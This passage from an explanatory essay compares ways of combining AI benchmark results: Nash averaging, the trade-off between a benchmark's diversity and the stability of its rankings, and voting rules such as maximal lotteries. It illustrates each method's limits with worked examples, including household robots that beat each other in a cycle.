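Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can include every available test without worrying that easy or repeated ones will bias the result. When they applied their method to Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs, whereas a uniform average had ranked several programs above them.

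The last row shows a drawback of Nash averaging. L and M tie because the weights are chosen to make them tie, so the score doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The weights also come from an imaginary opponent who looks for weaknesses without regard to what users need. In the simple version of the game used here, a broken test on which every model scores zero would receive all the weight and leave every model tied. An evaluator who removed that test would again be deciding which tests should count.

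### Diversity against stability

In the 2024 paper *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied how easily benchmark rankings change. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and its sensitivity by how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding other models to a benchmark that combines rankings.

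"Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks" reports that, across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive to trivial changes. This fits how weighted sums work, because if half the tasks favour one model and half favour another, their totals may be so close that a small change in one task decides which model ranks higher.

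A benchmark of ten nearly identical coding tests would give a stable ranking, but it would mostly measure coding. Adding tests of writing, vision and memory would make the score more general but the ranking less stable. Stability alone is therefore poor evidence that the weights are good.

Epoch AI warns that a model's score on its index may shift slightly even when that model has no new results, because all the curves are fitted together. In principle, one model's results could therefore reverse the order of two others with very close scores.

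### Treating tests as voters

Evaluators can also avoid comparing scales by using only the order of models on each test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Marc Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Alexander's method treats environments the same way, but here the number of tasks is finite and the evaluator can choose among established voting rules. Arrow's theorem still applies, so no rule can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions.

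They favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can assign probabilities to the agents instead of picking a single winner. An agent drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least as many votes as it loses against any rival. The three household robots that beat each other in a cycle each get a probability of one third, which shows the cycle that an average of scores would hide.

Lanctot and colleagues applied voting rules to results from game-playing agents, language models and people. They report that voting can be more robust than Elo ratings or Nash averaging, and that it predicted outcomes better than Elo in a complex seven-player game.

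Treating tasks as voters spares the evaluator from choosing a scale for the scores, but the evaluator must still choose which tasks vote. In the robots' cycle, robot X ranks first on laundry. If the evaluator replaces laundry with washing, drying and folding, and X, Y and Z finish in the same order on each as they did on laundry, X beats Y by four votes to one and Z by three to two. Maximal lotteries then choose X with certainty. Giving each of the three new tasks a third of a vote would restore the cycle, but the evaluator would first have to decide that they make up one chore.
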